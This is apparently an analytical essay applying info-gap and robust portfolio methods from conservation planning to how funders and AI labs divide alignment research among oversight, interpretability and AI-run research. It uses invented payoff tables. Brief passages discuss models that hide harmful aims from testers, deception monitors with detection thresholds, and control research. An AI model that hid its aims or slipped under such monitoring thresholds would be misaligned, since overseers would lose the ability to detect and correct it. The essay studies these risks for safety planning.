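The reserve overtakes captive breeding at α = 0.41, when the probability of demographic accidents has reached 70 percent and the probabilities of poaching and disease have each dropped to 6 percent. Captive breeding falls to last place at α = 0.71. Regan and colleagues report these changes at much lower values, about 0.15 and 0.4, but their own table and formulas give the higher figures, as do the robustness values below.

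| Lowest acceptable chance of survival | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 7% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regan and colleagues recommend the reserve to a manager who would accept a 7 percent chance of survival, and captive breeding to one who requires 12 percent. For a manager who requires more than 20 percent, they suggest lowering the requirement or looking for other options. By their formulas, however, the reserve and captive breeding are almost equally robust at 7 percent. The reserve is clearly more robust only for a manager who would accept less than 7 percent, and choosing it lowers the estimated chance of survival by 5.5 points.

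Most other rules select captive breeding. If all four causes are equally likely, its expected utility is 38 percent, compared with 16 percent for the reserve. It also has the smallest maximum regret. Apart from info-gap, only maximin selects the reserve, because the reserve's worst utility is 9 percent and captive breeding's is 1 percent. If the utilities are right and every set of probabilities gets equal weight, captive breeding has a higher expected value than the reserve under about 98 percent of them. Sprenger drew on this case in judging that info-gap improves on naive expected utility, but the case supports that judgement less strongly than the published crossing points suggest.

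### What happened to the rhinos

Captive breeding failed to increase the population, and capturing wild rhinos substantially harmed at least some of the groups they came from. Regan and colleagues wrote their info-gap analysis after this failure and chose the numbers themselves, so they did not predict the outcome, even though it appears to support info-gap.

They list five possible explanations. The original analysis may have left out a relevant threat, treated overlapping threats as separate, or ignored changes over time. The probabilities and utilities may have been wrong, or they may have been right and the rhinos were unlucky. An info-gap analysis of the probabilities and utilities tests only for errors in those numbers.

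Even then, the analysis can test for the wrong mistake. Regan and colleagues allowed the estimated utilities of all three options to be off by the same fraction, so an error in the utilities alone could never change the ranking. A more natural worry is that experts had overrated captive breeding in particular. If its true utilities were all 28 percent below the estimates and the reserve's were correct, the two options would tie. An alignment funder who doubts one agenda more than the others should likewise lower its estimated utilities separately.

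The table also cannot show that an option does harm. It has no row or column for leaving the animals alone, and an error measured as a fraction of a utility can reduce that utility to zero but not below. The invented agendas have the same problem. Safety research that speeds up AI capabilities could have a true payoff below zero, but a fractional error of less than 100 percent cannot turn a positive estimate negative. The planner should measure such errors in points, with a range wide enough to include harm.

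Finally, the four threats were familiar, but the table misdescribed how they worked. Regan and colleagues assumed that only one was at work, while noting that the rhino most likely suffered from all four at once. The three takeoff scenarios are simplified in a similar way, because they do not separate a fast takeoff in which models hide their aims from one in which they don't. Conservationists can correct this kind of mistake by studying animals in the field, but alignment researchers have much less to observe.

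### Dividing land

Conservation planners also build portfolios. They choose a set of sites for nature reserves under a limit on area or cost, often using a computer program and maps of where each species probably lives. *Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis* (Moilanen, Runge and colleagues, 2006) added info-gap robustness to these programs, on the principle that if two plans look equally valuable, planners should prefer the one less sensitive to errors in the data. This changed what the programs maximise, but the usual search methods still worked.

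In a companion study, Moilanen, Wintle and colleagues (2006) called their technique "distribution discounting". The planner lowers each site's predicted value according to how uncertain the prediction is, and then selects sites as before. Suppose one site has an 80 percent chance of holding a rare bird, with a margin of error of 40 points, and another has a 60 percent chance with a margin of 10. After subtracting the full margins, the planner gets 40 and 50 percent and chooses the second site. If the original predictions were right, the chosen site is 20 points less likely to hold the bird than the first.

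Discounting is easy to apply to research agendas. Suppose the expected values of oversight, interpretability and AI-run research are 6.4, 5.3 and 3.8, as before, and their margins of error are 4, 2 and 3. Subtracting half of each margin leaves 4.4, 4.3 and 2.3. With square-root returns, the best division changes from 49/34/17 to 45/43/12. The new division loses 0.05 points if the original estimates are right and gains 0.04 if the discounted ones are. Moving 9 percent of the budget to interpretability therefore makes almost no difference. A funder in this position would do better to check whether returns diminish as smoothly as the square root assumes.

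For reserves at sea, the main question may be how far apart to place them. Halpern, Regan and colleagues (2006), in *Accounting for uncertainty in marine reserve design*, reviewed several ways of modelling uncertainty and applied them to this question. Suppose young fish travel an estimated 50 kilometres and have to reach the next reserve to restock it. Reserves 40 kilometres apart can still restock each other if the estimate is 10 kilometres too high, and reserves 20 kilometres apart can do so if it is 30 too high. But with the more robust 20-kilometre spacing, ten reserves span only 180 kilometres of coast instead of 360.

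### When robustness means giving something up

Robustness has so far usually been a reason to spread money across scenarios, but it can also be a reason to concentrate it. A 2008 paper by McDonald-Madden, Baxter and Possingham, listed in Technion's bibliography of info-gap studies, *Conservation*, looked at how to divide money for protecting Sumatran tigers from poachers in Kerinci Seblat National Park. They did not know how much protection each extra sum would buy. The most robust division depended on the size of the budget, the performance managers would accept and the period over which they wanted to prevent extinction. In some cases it was triage, leaving some groups of tigers without funding to give others a better chance.

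Suppose a park has ten ranger teams and three groups of tigers, and each group seems to need three teams. Giving each group three teams should save all three, but it would save none if each group needs four. If the manager requires two groups to survive, the most robust plan gives five teams to each of two groups, which works even if each group needs five. However, this plan gives up the third group, which the manager could have saved if the original estimate was right.

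Research agendas may have a minimum size too. A funder who can barely pay for three full teams faces the same choice as the manager. Dropping one agenda frees money in case the other two cost more than expected, but the funder will have backed nothing useful if only the dropped agenda would have helped. The invented example has no minimum size, so it favours spreading the money more than a small funder's real options might.

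In a 2014 study of western burrowing owls in Nebraska's prairie dog colonies, Max Post van der Burg and colleagues found that the size of the budget mattered more than uncertainty. They compared paying for the actions that produced the most owls with paying for those that produced the most owls per dollar. The first strategy was best from a full budget, which covered every site, down to about half that amount. Below that, cheaper actions were better. Uncertainty about how the owls would respond did not change the choice under a full budget, and added only a slight trade-off between robustness and expected performance under a smaller one.

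Info-gap analysis sometimes leaves the decision unchanged. Arnold and colleagues compared strategies for supplying people with water while protecting plants along the Kuiseb River in Namibia. Greater uncertainty about floods made all the strategies perform worse, but hardly changed their ranking on either goal.

An action can rank high for robustness and still do little good. In 2011 van der Burg and Tyre studied the mountain plover, an endangered bird whose nests managers can mark for protection. An ordinary sensitivity analysis suggested that protecting nests would have little effect on population growth. Info-gap analysis nevertheless favoured marking as many nests as possible, because the survival of adult and young birds was so uncertain. That advice may be sensible for managers who can do little else.

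### Monitoring or acting

Money spent on research cannot be spent on protecting animals. *Managing uncertainty in movement knowledge for environmental decisions* describes three responses to uncertainty: gather more information, act on what is already known, or look for a plan that meets the goal without resolving the uncertainty. It cites a study of koalas in which better biological knowledge was worth its cost only with an extremely large budget and a long time frame, because only then could managers afford actions such as restoring habitat, which the research might have shown to be best. Similarly, a small alignment funder gains little from learning which agenda is best if it cannot afford that agenda.

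*Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines how managers of Barrow Island, off Western Australia, could detect the Asian house gecko, an invasive lizard, before it spreads. The analysts had to choose a threshold, the size of population that surveillance must be able to find. Raising the threshold made the plan more robust to errors in the model, but it did so by weakening the requirement, since more geckos could live on the island before anyone had to find them.

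The same tradeoff could mislead a lab that monitors its models for deception. A monitoring plan designed to catch only large, frequent deceptions would tolerate more error than one designed to catch rare ones, so it would score higher on robustness. Whether it was safer would depend on how much damage a model could do before reaching the threshold, which is harder to estimate than how fast geckos breed.

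In 2024 Liu and colleagues applied info-gap to a fuller portfolio, dividing money among quarantine, surveillance and eradication. These act one after another, so money spent on keeping an invader out affects how much there is to find and remove. Research agendas can also depend on one another. For instance, AI-run alignment research may be worth more if people can supervise the systems that do it. The invented table adds up the agendas' payoffs as if they were independent.

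### The exchange in *Ecological Applications*

*Ecological Applications*, the journal that published the rhino paper, later published a dispute over whether ecologists should use the method at all. In *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) repeated the locality objection, warning ecologists that local measures of robustness are "utterly unsuitable" where the range of possibilities is vast and nothing indicates which are likely.

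The warning undermined a distinction that Regan and colleagues had drawn in 2005 between info-gap and ordinary sensitivity analysis. Both are kinds of stability analysis, which tests a result only near the chosen values. Info-gap is a stability analysis because its calculation stops at the first failure. Regan and colleagues had criticised ordinary sensitivity analysis for this limitation, but argued that info-gap was different because its horizon of uncertainty has no limit. Unlike ordinary sensitivity analysis, info-gap varies all the numbers together and shows how far they can move before the decision fails.

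Mark Burgman and Helen Regan, who co-wrote the rhino paper, replied in 2014 with a letter arguing that info-gap fills a gap in ecological applications. They dismissed some of the criticism as "haggling over terminology". Sniedovich answered in *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) that maximin and the radius of stability already filled that gap.

The two sides were partly arguing about different gaps, one in mathematics and one in ecological practice. Mathematicians had the tools decades earlier, but many ecologists were still choosing reserves and rescue plans as if their data had no errors. Info-gap gave those ecologists a routine for asking how much error a plan could tolerate. That is a reason to adopt a routine of this kind, though not necessarily info-gap. Sniedovich points out in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that robustness curves are ordinary Pareto curves,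 which show how much of one goal a planner must give up to get more of another, and that maximin analysts can draw them too.

Neither side conceded much in the journal, but they had agreed on more in an earlier exchange. According to *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, in 2008 Burgman did not contest Sniedovich's formal results, and argued that no method can guarantee that the truth lies in the safe region around an estimate. Sniedovich accepted that info-gap correctly measures the size of that region, but did not accept that this protects anyone against severe uncertainty. An alignment funder can accept both positions by reporting a robustness score as the distance from a stated estimate to failure and including the evidence for the estimate.

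### Recent uses and the lack of outcomes

Ecologists have kept using info-gap since the dispute. Technion lists studies from 2021 to 2024 on hunting greylag geese, the survival of a prairie butterfly, and whether diverse forests or single-species plantations store carbon better where fires are a risk. Other planners have moved away from a single estimate. For example, the software package *robust.prioritizr* selects conservation areas that hold up across several climate scenarios. This approach suits alignment funders better too, because they can list several accounts of takeoff more easily than they can defend one.

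None of the info-gap studies described here tracked species managed under the method and compared them with species managed another way. *When do conservation planning methods deliver* comes closer to testing results by simulating how well several methods of choosing reserves represent and preserve species when the data contain errors. It allows for uncertain land costs and landscapes that change over time, and its main criticism is that planners seldom examine how such errors affect their plans. A simulation can compare methods thousands of times, which is impossible with real reserves, but its results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how landscapes behave.

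The Sumatran rhino is still one of the few cases where the outcome is known, and it supports a narrower lesson than "choose the robust option". Captive breeding meant taking animals from a tiny wild population before anyone knew whether the programme would work. A small trial would have meant losing fewer animals if the programme failed, but it would also have used up time the species might not have had. Alignment funders face the same choice with research that could speed up AI capabilities, because they cannot withdraw a published result.

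## How labs and funders divide alignment research today

Regan and colleagues published every number behind their analysis of the Sumatran rhino. AI companies and alignment funders tend to publish only a strategy and sometimes a total, so outsiders have to infer the decision rule. They can't identify it from budget shares alone, because a planner who maximises expected value also spreads money when returns diminish. The reasons decision makers give for their budgets are better evidence.

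### Two earlier arguments about doubtful assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should start from different assumptions because nobody knows how future AI systems will work. Some of the research will turn out to be useless, but at least one team is more likely to be right. For example, teams that expect future systems to resemble today's can test today's systems, while teams that doubt this have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles.

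On this view, a line of research is worth funding if it rests on reasonable assumptions that other groups have neglected. Krakovna defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on these grounds. She also suggested that funders could hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

Suppose assumption X has a 60 percent chance of being true, Y is true otherwise, and a funder can pay for two teams. If both teams assume X, there is a 40 percent chance that neither is working on the right problem. If one team assumes X and the other assumes Y, one of the teams is certain to be working on the right problem, but it may be too small to solve it alone.

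Worley, in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives nearly the opposite advice. He expects most outcomes to be close to either complete success or catastrophe. Other things being equal, he would therefore rather ignore a research programme that would have worked (a false negative) than pursue one that unexpectedly fails (a false positive). He recommends making as few doubtful assumptions as possible. If a programme depends on five independent assumptions, each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 33 percent. With two such assumptions, the chance is 64 percent.

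Krakovna would fund some programmes because their assumptions are unusual, while Worley would drop a programme with doubtful assumptions even if nobody else was exploring them. If every funder followed Worley, they might all rely on the same few assumptions, and one mistake could undermine all their research. Following Krakovna instead would mean paying for many programmes that were each likely to fail.

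The choice depends on how much harm a false positive does. A failed research project wastes money and several people's time. Worley worries about a later catastrophe, in which a company trusts a method that does not work and deploys a dangerous system. His argument is therefore stronger for deployment decisions than for grants, unless researchers are so scarce that the failed project displaced a better one.

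Both arguments are about robustness, but Worley applies it to each programme and Krakovna to the whole portfolio. In the invented example, at a requirement of 3.5 points, interpretability is the most robust single agenda, but the best portfolio that always meets the requirement gives it no money.

### Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the word "portfolio" in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company said it found a wide range of scenarios plausible and grouped them by how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, making advanced AI safe is impossible, so nobody should build it.

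Anthropic aimed its research mainly at scenarios where alignment is difficult but possible, because it expected the research to make the most difference there. If alignment is easy, a catastrophic failure is unlikely with or without Anthropic's work. If alignment is impossible, better techniques will not help, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and warn others.

This is close to expected-value reasoning, although Anthropic attached no probabilities to the three groups of scenarios. The reasoning partly works without them. If every technical agenda has a payoff of about zero in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, only the intermediate scenarios affect the ranking of agendas, however likely they are.

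Anthropic would still need a view about which kind of intermediate scenario was more likely. It expected to make steady progress in the easier intermediate cases by refining existing training methods, but thought interpretability might be the best option in the harder ones. These cases roughly correspond to S1 (slow takeoff, visible faults) and S2 (slow takeoff, hidden bad aims) in the example. If only those two scenarios mattered, oversight would have the higher expected value when the probability of S1 was above 45 percent, and interpretability would otherwise.

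Part of Anthropic's 2023 strategy resembles a robustness rule. The company wanted better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to tell how safe a system is. Measuring safety is useful in all three groups of scenarios because it can confirm that a system is safe, reveal remaining risks or show that the techniques have failed. Anthropic also said it should act as though a pessimistic scenario were still possible until it had enough evidence against one. This default is cautious, but it isn't maximin, because Anthropic did not choose its whole programme to suit the worst case.

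By 2026, Anthropic was also distinguishing scenarios by how much of AI development AI would take over. In the most extreme scenario, AI systems improve themselves and only the supply of compute limits the pace. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is "least certain about" whether alignment can be solved in that case. The company fears that rare cases of misalignment could multiply from one generation of models to the next. It would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up.

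None of the rules in the earlier sections covers a pause, because they all take the scenarios as given and choose research to suit them. A pause would make S3 (fast takeoff) less likely. If it ruled out S3 and left S1 and S2 in the same proportion, the expected value of oversight would rise from 6.4 to 7.75 points. Work on making a pause possible could therefore change which research is worth funding.

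In September 2026, Anthropic also released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent.

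The 6 percent figure covers one week and leaves out the compute that serves customers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not directly measure the company's total safety effort. An interpretability team, for example, could need many researchers and few chips. The figure also combines all safety work, so it does not show how Anthropic divides money between interpretability and other agendas.

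Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so research took about 60 percent. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research still took 60 percent and the July week was typical, safety compute would have cost roughly $360 million that quarter. That would be 3.6 percent of all the company's compute, compared with the 5 percent at which Gan's model starts.

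AI-run research, the third agenda in the example, is becoming easier to pursue at Anthropic. The company estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate covers both capabilities and safety research. It is evidence that AI can do more of this research, but not that the research makes AI safer.

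Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety first among the five goals the company judges itself by. An info-gap analysis would need a more precise requirement, such as a maximum acceptable probability that a model hides harmful aims from its testers.

### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., April 2025) explains which risks Google DeepMind's researchers work on. It says developers face an "evidence dilemma" because they have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause them. The researchers work on a risk once they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, even if the risk does not yet look likely. They defer more speculative problems, including goal drift (a gradual change in what a system is trying to do) and new dangers from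 superintelligence.

Shah and colleagues focus on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They leave out honest mistakes by AI, which they consider much less likely to cause severe harm and which ordinary engineering practices such as testing can reduce further. They also leave out structural risks, such as the gradual handover of decisions to AI under competitive pressure, because a single developer can do little about them. An expected-value calculation would use the same judgements about likelihood and about where effort will help, but Shah and colleagues do not put numbers on them.

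Shah and colleagues' approach to timing is closer to robust satisficing. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers could put in place quickly if they had to. Some other methods might eventually offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Shah and colleagues mostly choose methods that fit the way companies already train AI, accepting imperfections so that the methods are ready sooner.

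This protects against error in the arrival date, but it depends on another assumption. Shah and colleagues expect no large jump in general capabilities while compute and research effort increase gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, since AI might speed up its own development. But each system must be only somewhat more capable than the last, so that researchers can test their methods at every step.

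The assumption lets them plan for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. They acknowledge that if AI jumped in a single step from today's chatbots to replacing all human economic activity, they would very likely have missed some major problem. Sniedovich's objection to local robustness applies here too, because the plan may tolerate large errors about dates, but a sudden jump falls outside the range it covers.

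Shah and colleagues also combine methods that should not all fail together. Scalable oversight and better training are meant to produce an aligned model. If they fail, monitoring and limits on what the model can access are meant to stop it from doing harm. Interpretability supports both lines of defence. Monitoring is most valuable when training has failed, but the invented table leaves out this link.

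### OpenAI and the Alignment Project

OpenAI does its own alignment research and funds outside work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that much of its internal effort goes into methods that can keep up as models become more capable. It has granted $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

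One of OpenAI's reasons is comparative advantage. Its researchers can use frontier models and large amounts of compute that outsiders often can't access, while independent teams can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. A planner who maximises expected value would also assign work this way.

OpenAI's other reason is to guard against being wrong by having independent researchers do "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. This reasoning fits the info-gap analysis with ellipsoidal sets, as long as no single development could make both OpenAI's methods and the outsiders' alternatives fail.

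How well the grant protects OpenAI also depends on its size relative to the internal work, and the announcement gives no figure for that. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years. That percentage cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 percent, because OpenAI tied it to a fixed amount of compute. If a company's compute triples every year, 20 percent of one year's compute is only about 2 percent of its compute two years later.

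The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied nearly half of the new money. Microsoft and an Australian government body also joined, while Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers. The fund supports independent research, but some of its money comes from the companies whose methods that research is meant to complement. A fall in those companies' revenue could reduce both their own research and the outside research they fund.

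The rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for a single quarter is ten times the whole £27 million fund (about $36 million). This comparison makes the company's contribution look larger than it is, because a mathematician's salary can pay for a lot of theory, while large experiments use up compute quickly.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. UK AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. It shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects received funding, in fields from learning theory to economics and cognitive science.

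Ranking proposals one at a time by these criteria leaves out the benefits of combining them, as it did in the invented example. UK AISI does value variety, and says the mix of fields reflects its belief that alignment needs many disciplines. But projects from different disciplines can depend on the same scenario. An economist's project and a mathematician's might both need five years, in which case neither would be finished if takeoff started in two.

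Some of the chosen projects rest on different assumptions about how AI will be built. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system that explains and checks hypotheses, and whose checking component is trained to pursue as few aims of its own as possible. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, their project could speed up progress in AI capabilities.

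OpenAI and UK AISI explain in their grant announcements why variety is useful. But neither states a minimum result that its grants must achieve, or calculates how wrong its assumptions could be before the grants miss it, so the announcements are not info-gap analyses.

### Philanthropic funders and the spread of researchers

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the widest picture of who works on what. Its reviewers estimated how many full-time researchers worked on most agendas, and labelled some agendas by the difficulty of the case they are meant to handle. The reviewers spent about two hours on each line of research and relied on public information. Coefficient Giving, one of the funders the review covers, paid for it.

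| Line of research | Full-time researchers | Case it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | 100 or more | average |
| Reverse engineering models' computations | 100–200 | worst |
| Breaking models' internal activity into simple features | 50–100 | average |
| Testing whether models deceive | 30–80 | worst |
| Lie detectors for models | 10–50 | pessimistic |
| Control: getting useful work from models that may be hostile | 5–50 | worst |
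| AI with mathematical safety guarantees | 10–100 | worst |
| Predicting rare, extreme behaviour from a model's internals | 1–10 | worst |

The table leaves out the largest group, the people who improve models by repeatedly adjusting their behaviour. Arb Research estimates that there are more than 500 of them. It lists the assumptions behind their work but does not label its case. Those assumptions include that progress is smooth, that it is hard for a model to start being deceptive, and that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Under Worley's rule, such a long list would count heavily against the work. The work also has commercial value, so the number of people doing it is weak evidence that companies think the assumptions are likely to be true.

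Interpretability is also a large field, with estimates that add up to between 380 and 930 people, though anyone who works on several topics may be counted more than once. The estimates for using AI to supervise, explain or improve AI add up to between 20 and 80 people, excluding debate between AI systems, for which the review gives no figure. In the invented example, by contrast, the maximin allocation put more than half the money into AI-run research. The comparison is rough because the review's headings don't match the three agendas, and staff counts leave out the research that AI systems now do.

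Coefficient Giving supports work on both average and worst cases, including capability tests, lie detectors and AI with mathematical guarantees. It advertised $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, is listed alongside several small theoretical agendas, one of which has only about three researchers. Both patterns fit Krakovna's advice to cover neglected assumptions, but they also fit maximizing expected value when returns diminish.

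Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 percent of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. The share does not closely follow how much danger the leaders see. It was below 5 percent at one company whose leaders had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent, and below 1 percent at another whose leaders had put it at 20 percent. An expected-value planner could accept this difference if the second company had fewer useful safety projects to staff.

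### How timelines affect spending preferences

People who advise on these budgets disagree partly because they expect AI to arrive at different times. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk shared their answers to a survey. Their median date for AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 was 25 percent. Those who expected AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in dates could account for only about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates.

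The date respondents expected mattered more for their views on spending. Those who expected this kind of AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. The combined average was slightly below zero. This average is hard to interpret because some respondents may have assumed that money for one cause had to come from another, while others may have favoured more funding for every cause.

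If the respondents' dates caused their preferences, a revision like the AI Futures Project's in November could turn a slight preference for spending less on misaligned AI into a preference for spending more, without any new evidence about which alignment methods work.

The respondents agreed more about the danger of people using AI to seize power. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing this, but none of the three agendas in the example would do so. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research when picking up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and advocacy and policy ranked higher. The guests were a selected group, and several widely read papers circulated before the meeting had argued for more attention to seizures of power. Their answers still raise the question of how much of the next pound should go to alignment research at all, before it is divided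 among oversight, interpretability and AI-run research.

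## Building and revising a robust portfolio

The rules compared so far can together form a procedure for dividing one budget. The numbers below come from the same invented table. In it, scalable oversight (A) suits S1, where models' faults are visible; interpretability (B) suits S2, where models hide bad aims; and AI-run alignment research (C) suits S3, the fast takeoff.

### Fixing the requirement

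Raising the requirement from 4.72 to 4.74 points removed all funding from interpretability. Someone who has seen the ranking can therefore pick a requirement that suits their favourite agenda. The people who set the requirement should write it down, with a reason and a date, before anyone calculates which portfolio wins.

A funder can defend a requirement by basing it on what the same money could achieve elsewhere. If the funder thinks that spending the whole budget on AI policy would remove 4 points of risk, an alignment portfolio should remove at least 4 points to be as good a use of the money. That figure is also a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. But if the same people judge policy and alignment work on the same scale, a mistake about the scale affects both estimates.

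Something has gone wrong if nobody can name a consequence of missing the requirement, or if someone proposes a new requirement after the results come in. A funder with good grounds for a change should record them and rerun every comparison, including the ones whose results they liked.

### Ranking whole portfolios

The next step is to rank whole portfolios, not single agendas. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust portfolio decision analysis*, show how to do this when experts disagree. They considered three levels of public research spending on each of five energy technologies, giving 243 possible portfolios. Three research teams had separately asked experts how much the spending would improve each technology, and had arrived at different probabilities.

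Baker and colleagues dropped a portfolio if another did at least as well under all three teams' probabilities and better under at least one, which left thirteen. All thirteen funded electricity from biomass at the highest level and nuclear power above the lowest level, so a government could make both choices without deciding which team was right.

Projects that appear in every surviving portfolio are core, those that appear in none are exterior, and the rest are borderline. Core and exterior projects keep their status when new evidence rules out some of the probabilities, but they can lose it when a new expert adds a view nobody had considered. In the agenda example, the two forecasters who expect a slow takeoff both rate AI-run research below oversight, so AI-run research is exterior. Adding the forecaster who gives fast takeoff an 80 percent probability makes it borderline, and with linear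 payoffs every division of the full budget then survives.

The method is more useful when returns diminish. With the square-root returns used earlier, every surviving portfolio gives at least 8 percent of the budget to oversight, 24 percent to interpretability and 12 percent to AI-run research, whichever mixture of the three forecasts the funder believes. The funder can commit that 44 percent without waiting for the forecasters to agree.

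The funder needs a further rule to choose among the remaining portfolios, and the choice can depend heavily on the rule. In the energy study, averaging the teams' probabilities, minimising the largest regret and maximising the worst expected result each led to a different portfolio. The portfolio chosen by the last rule ranked among the three worst of the thirteen under half of the weightings that Baker and colleagues tried. A funder should therefore use at least two rules, and start from every estimate that has serious support.

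The table below does this for a requirement of 4. Many portfolios meet that requirement whatever the probabilities are, so each of the first two rows shows the one with the highest expected value. The second row swaps the probabilities of S1 and S3.

| Method | A: oversight | B: interpretability | C: AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of 4, estimate 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
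| Guarantee of 4, estimate 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Minimax regret | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Smallest share | 5% | 9% | 27% |

The smallest shares add up to 41 percent of the budget, and the funder can commit that much at once. The two estimates differ on the probability of S3, and therefore on takeoff speed, but this doesn't affect how to spend the rest, because both guaranteed portfolios remove exactly 4 points in S3. The 44/9/47 portfolio removes 6.2 points in S1 and 4 in S2, while the 5/68/27 portfolio removes 4 in S1 and 7.1 in S2. The choice between them therefore depends only on whether S1 is more than about 1.45 times as likely as S2.

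A funder should write a note like this for every remaining disagreement, naming the assumption and the value at which the answer changes. If they can write only that experts differ, they need to analyze the disagreement further.

Borderline agendas may deserve a small first investment. *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues, 2017) describes an analysis that helped a group of Nordic steel and engineering companies plan a shared business platform. The analysis identified core actions to pursue and borderline ones that the companies could start small and expand later. A funder could pay for a small interpretability team with room to grow, provided the team is large enough to achieve anything. The paper also cites evidence that executives who don't state how likely they think the scenarios are come to favour the ones they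 find attractive, so a list with no unwelcome scenarios is a warning sign.

### Counting what others fund

If other funders have already spent an amount equal to this funder's budget on oversight, protection starts at 10 points in S1, 4 in S2 and 1 in S3. To raise the worst case as far as possible, the funder should give 90 percent of its budget to AI-run research and 10 percent to interpretability, which brings both S2 and S3 up to 7.6 points. The 21/25/54 mix, which gives the best guarantee when a funder acts alone, would leave S3 at 5.73.

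The higher guarantee comes with a much lower expected benefit. At the original probabilities, the funder's own money removes an expected 3.95 points, compared with 6.4 if it all goes to oversight.

With linear payoffs, a funder who maximises expected value can ignore other funders, because the next dollar for oversight does as much good as the last. With diminishing returns, both rules favour less crowded agendas. If returns follow a square root, for example, other funders have already spent slightly more on oversight than the best joint portfolio would, so the expected-value maximiser should give oversight nothing and split the money 66/34 between interpretability and AI-run research.

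Arb Research lists the funders of many agendas, but its estimates of how many people work on each are rough. For unlearning (trying to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model), the range is 10 to 50 people. A funder should run the calculation at both ends of the range. It should also consider how other funders will react, because fast takeoff will go unfunded if two funders each expect the other to cover it.

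Funders could avoid this by publishing their plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where labs, cloud providers and governments would file plans for specified crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Funders could file the same kind of plan for their budgets. The paper cites experiments with climate-threshold games in which players preferred to cooperate, but cooperative investment collapsed when they did not know where the threshold lay.

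### Checking for harm

Spillover, where safety work also speeds up capabilities, could turn a payoff negative. If it changed oversight's payoff in S3 from 1 to −3, oversight's expected value would fall only from 6.4 to 5.6. That would remain the highest of the three unless the S3 payoff dropped below −4.5. But oversight's robustness at a requirement of 3.5 would fall much further, from 0.54 to 0.24. A funder who looked only at expected values could easily miss the change.

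An agenda that does harm in one scenario can still belong in a portfolio, because other agendas can offset the harm. With the new payoff, the portfolio with the best guarantee gives 17 percent to oversight, 21 percent to interpretability and 62 percent to AI-run research. It removes 4.43 points in every scenario, compared with 4.73 before.

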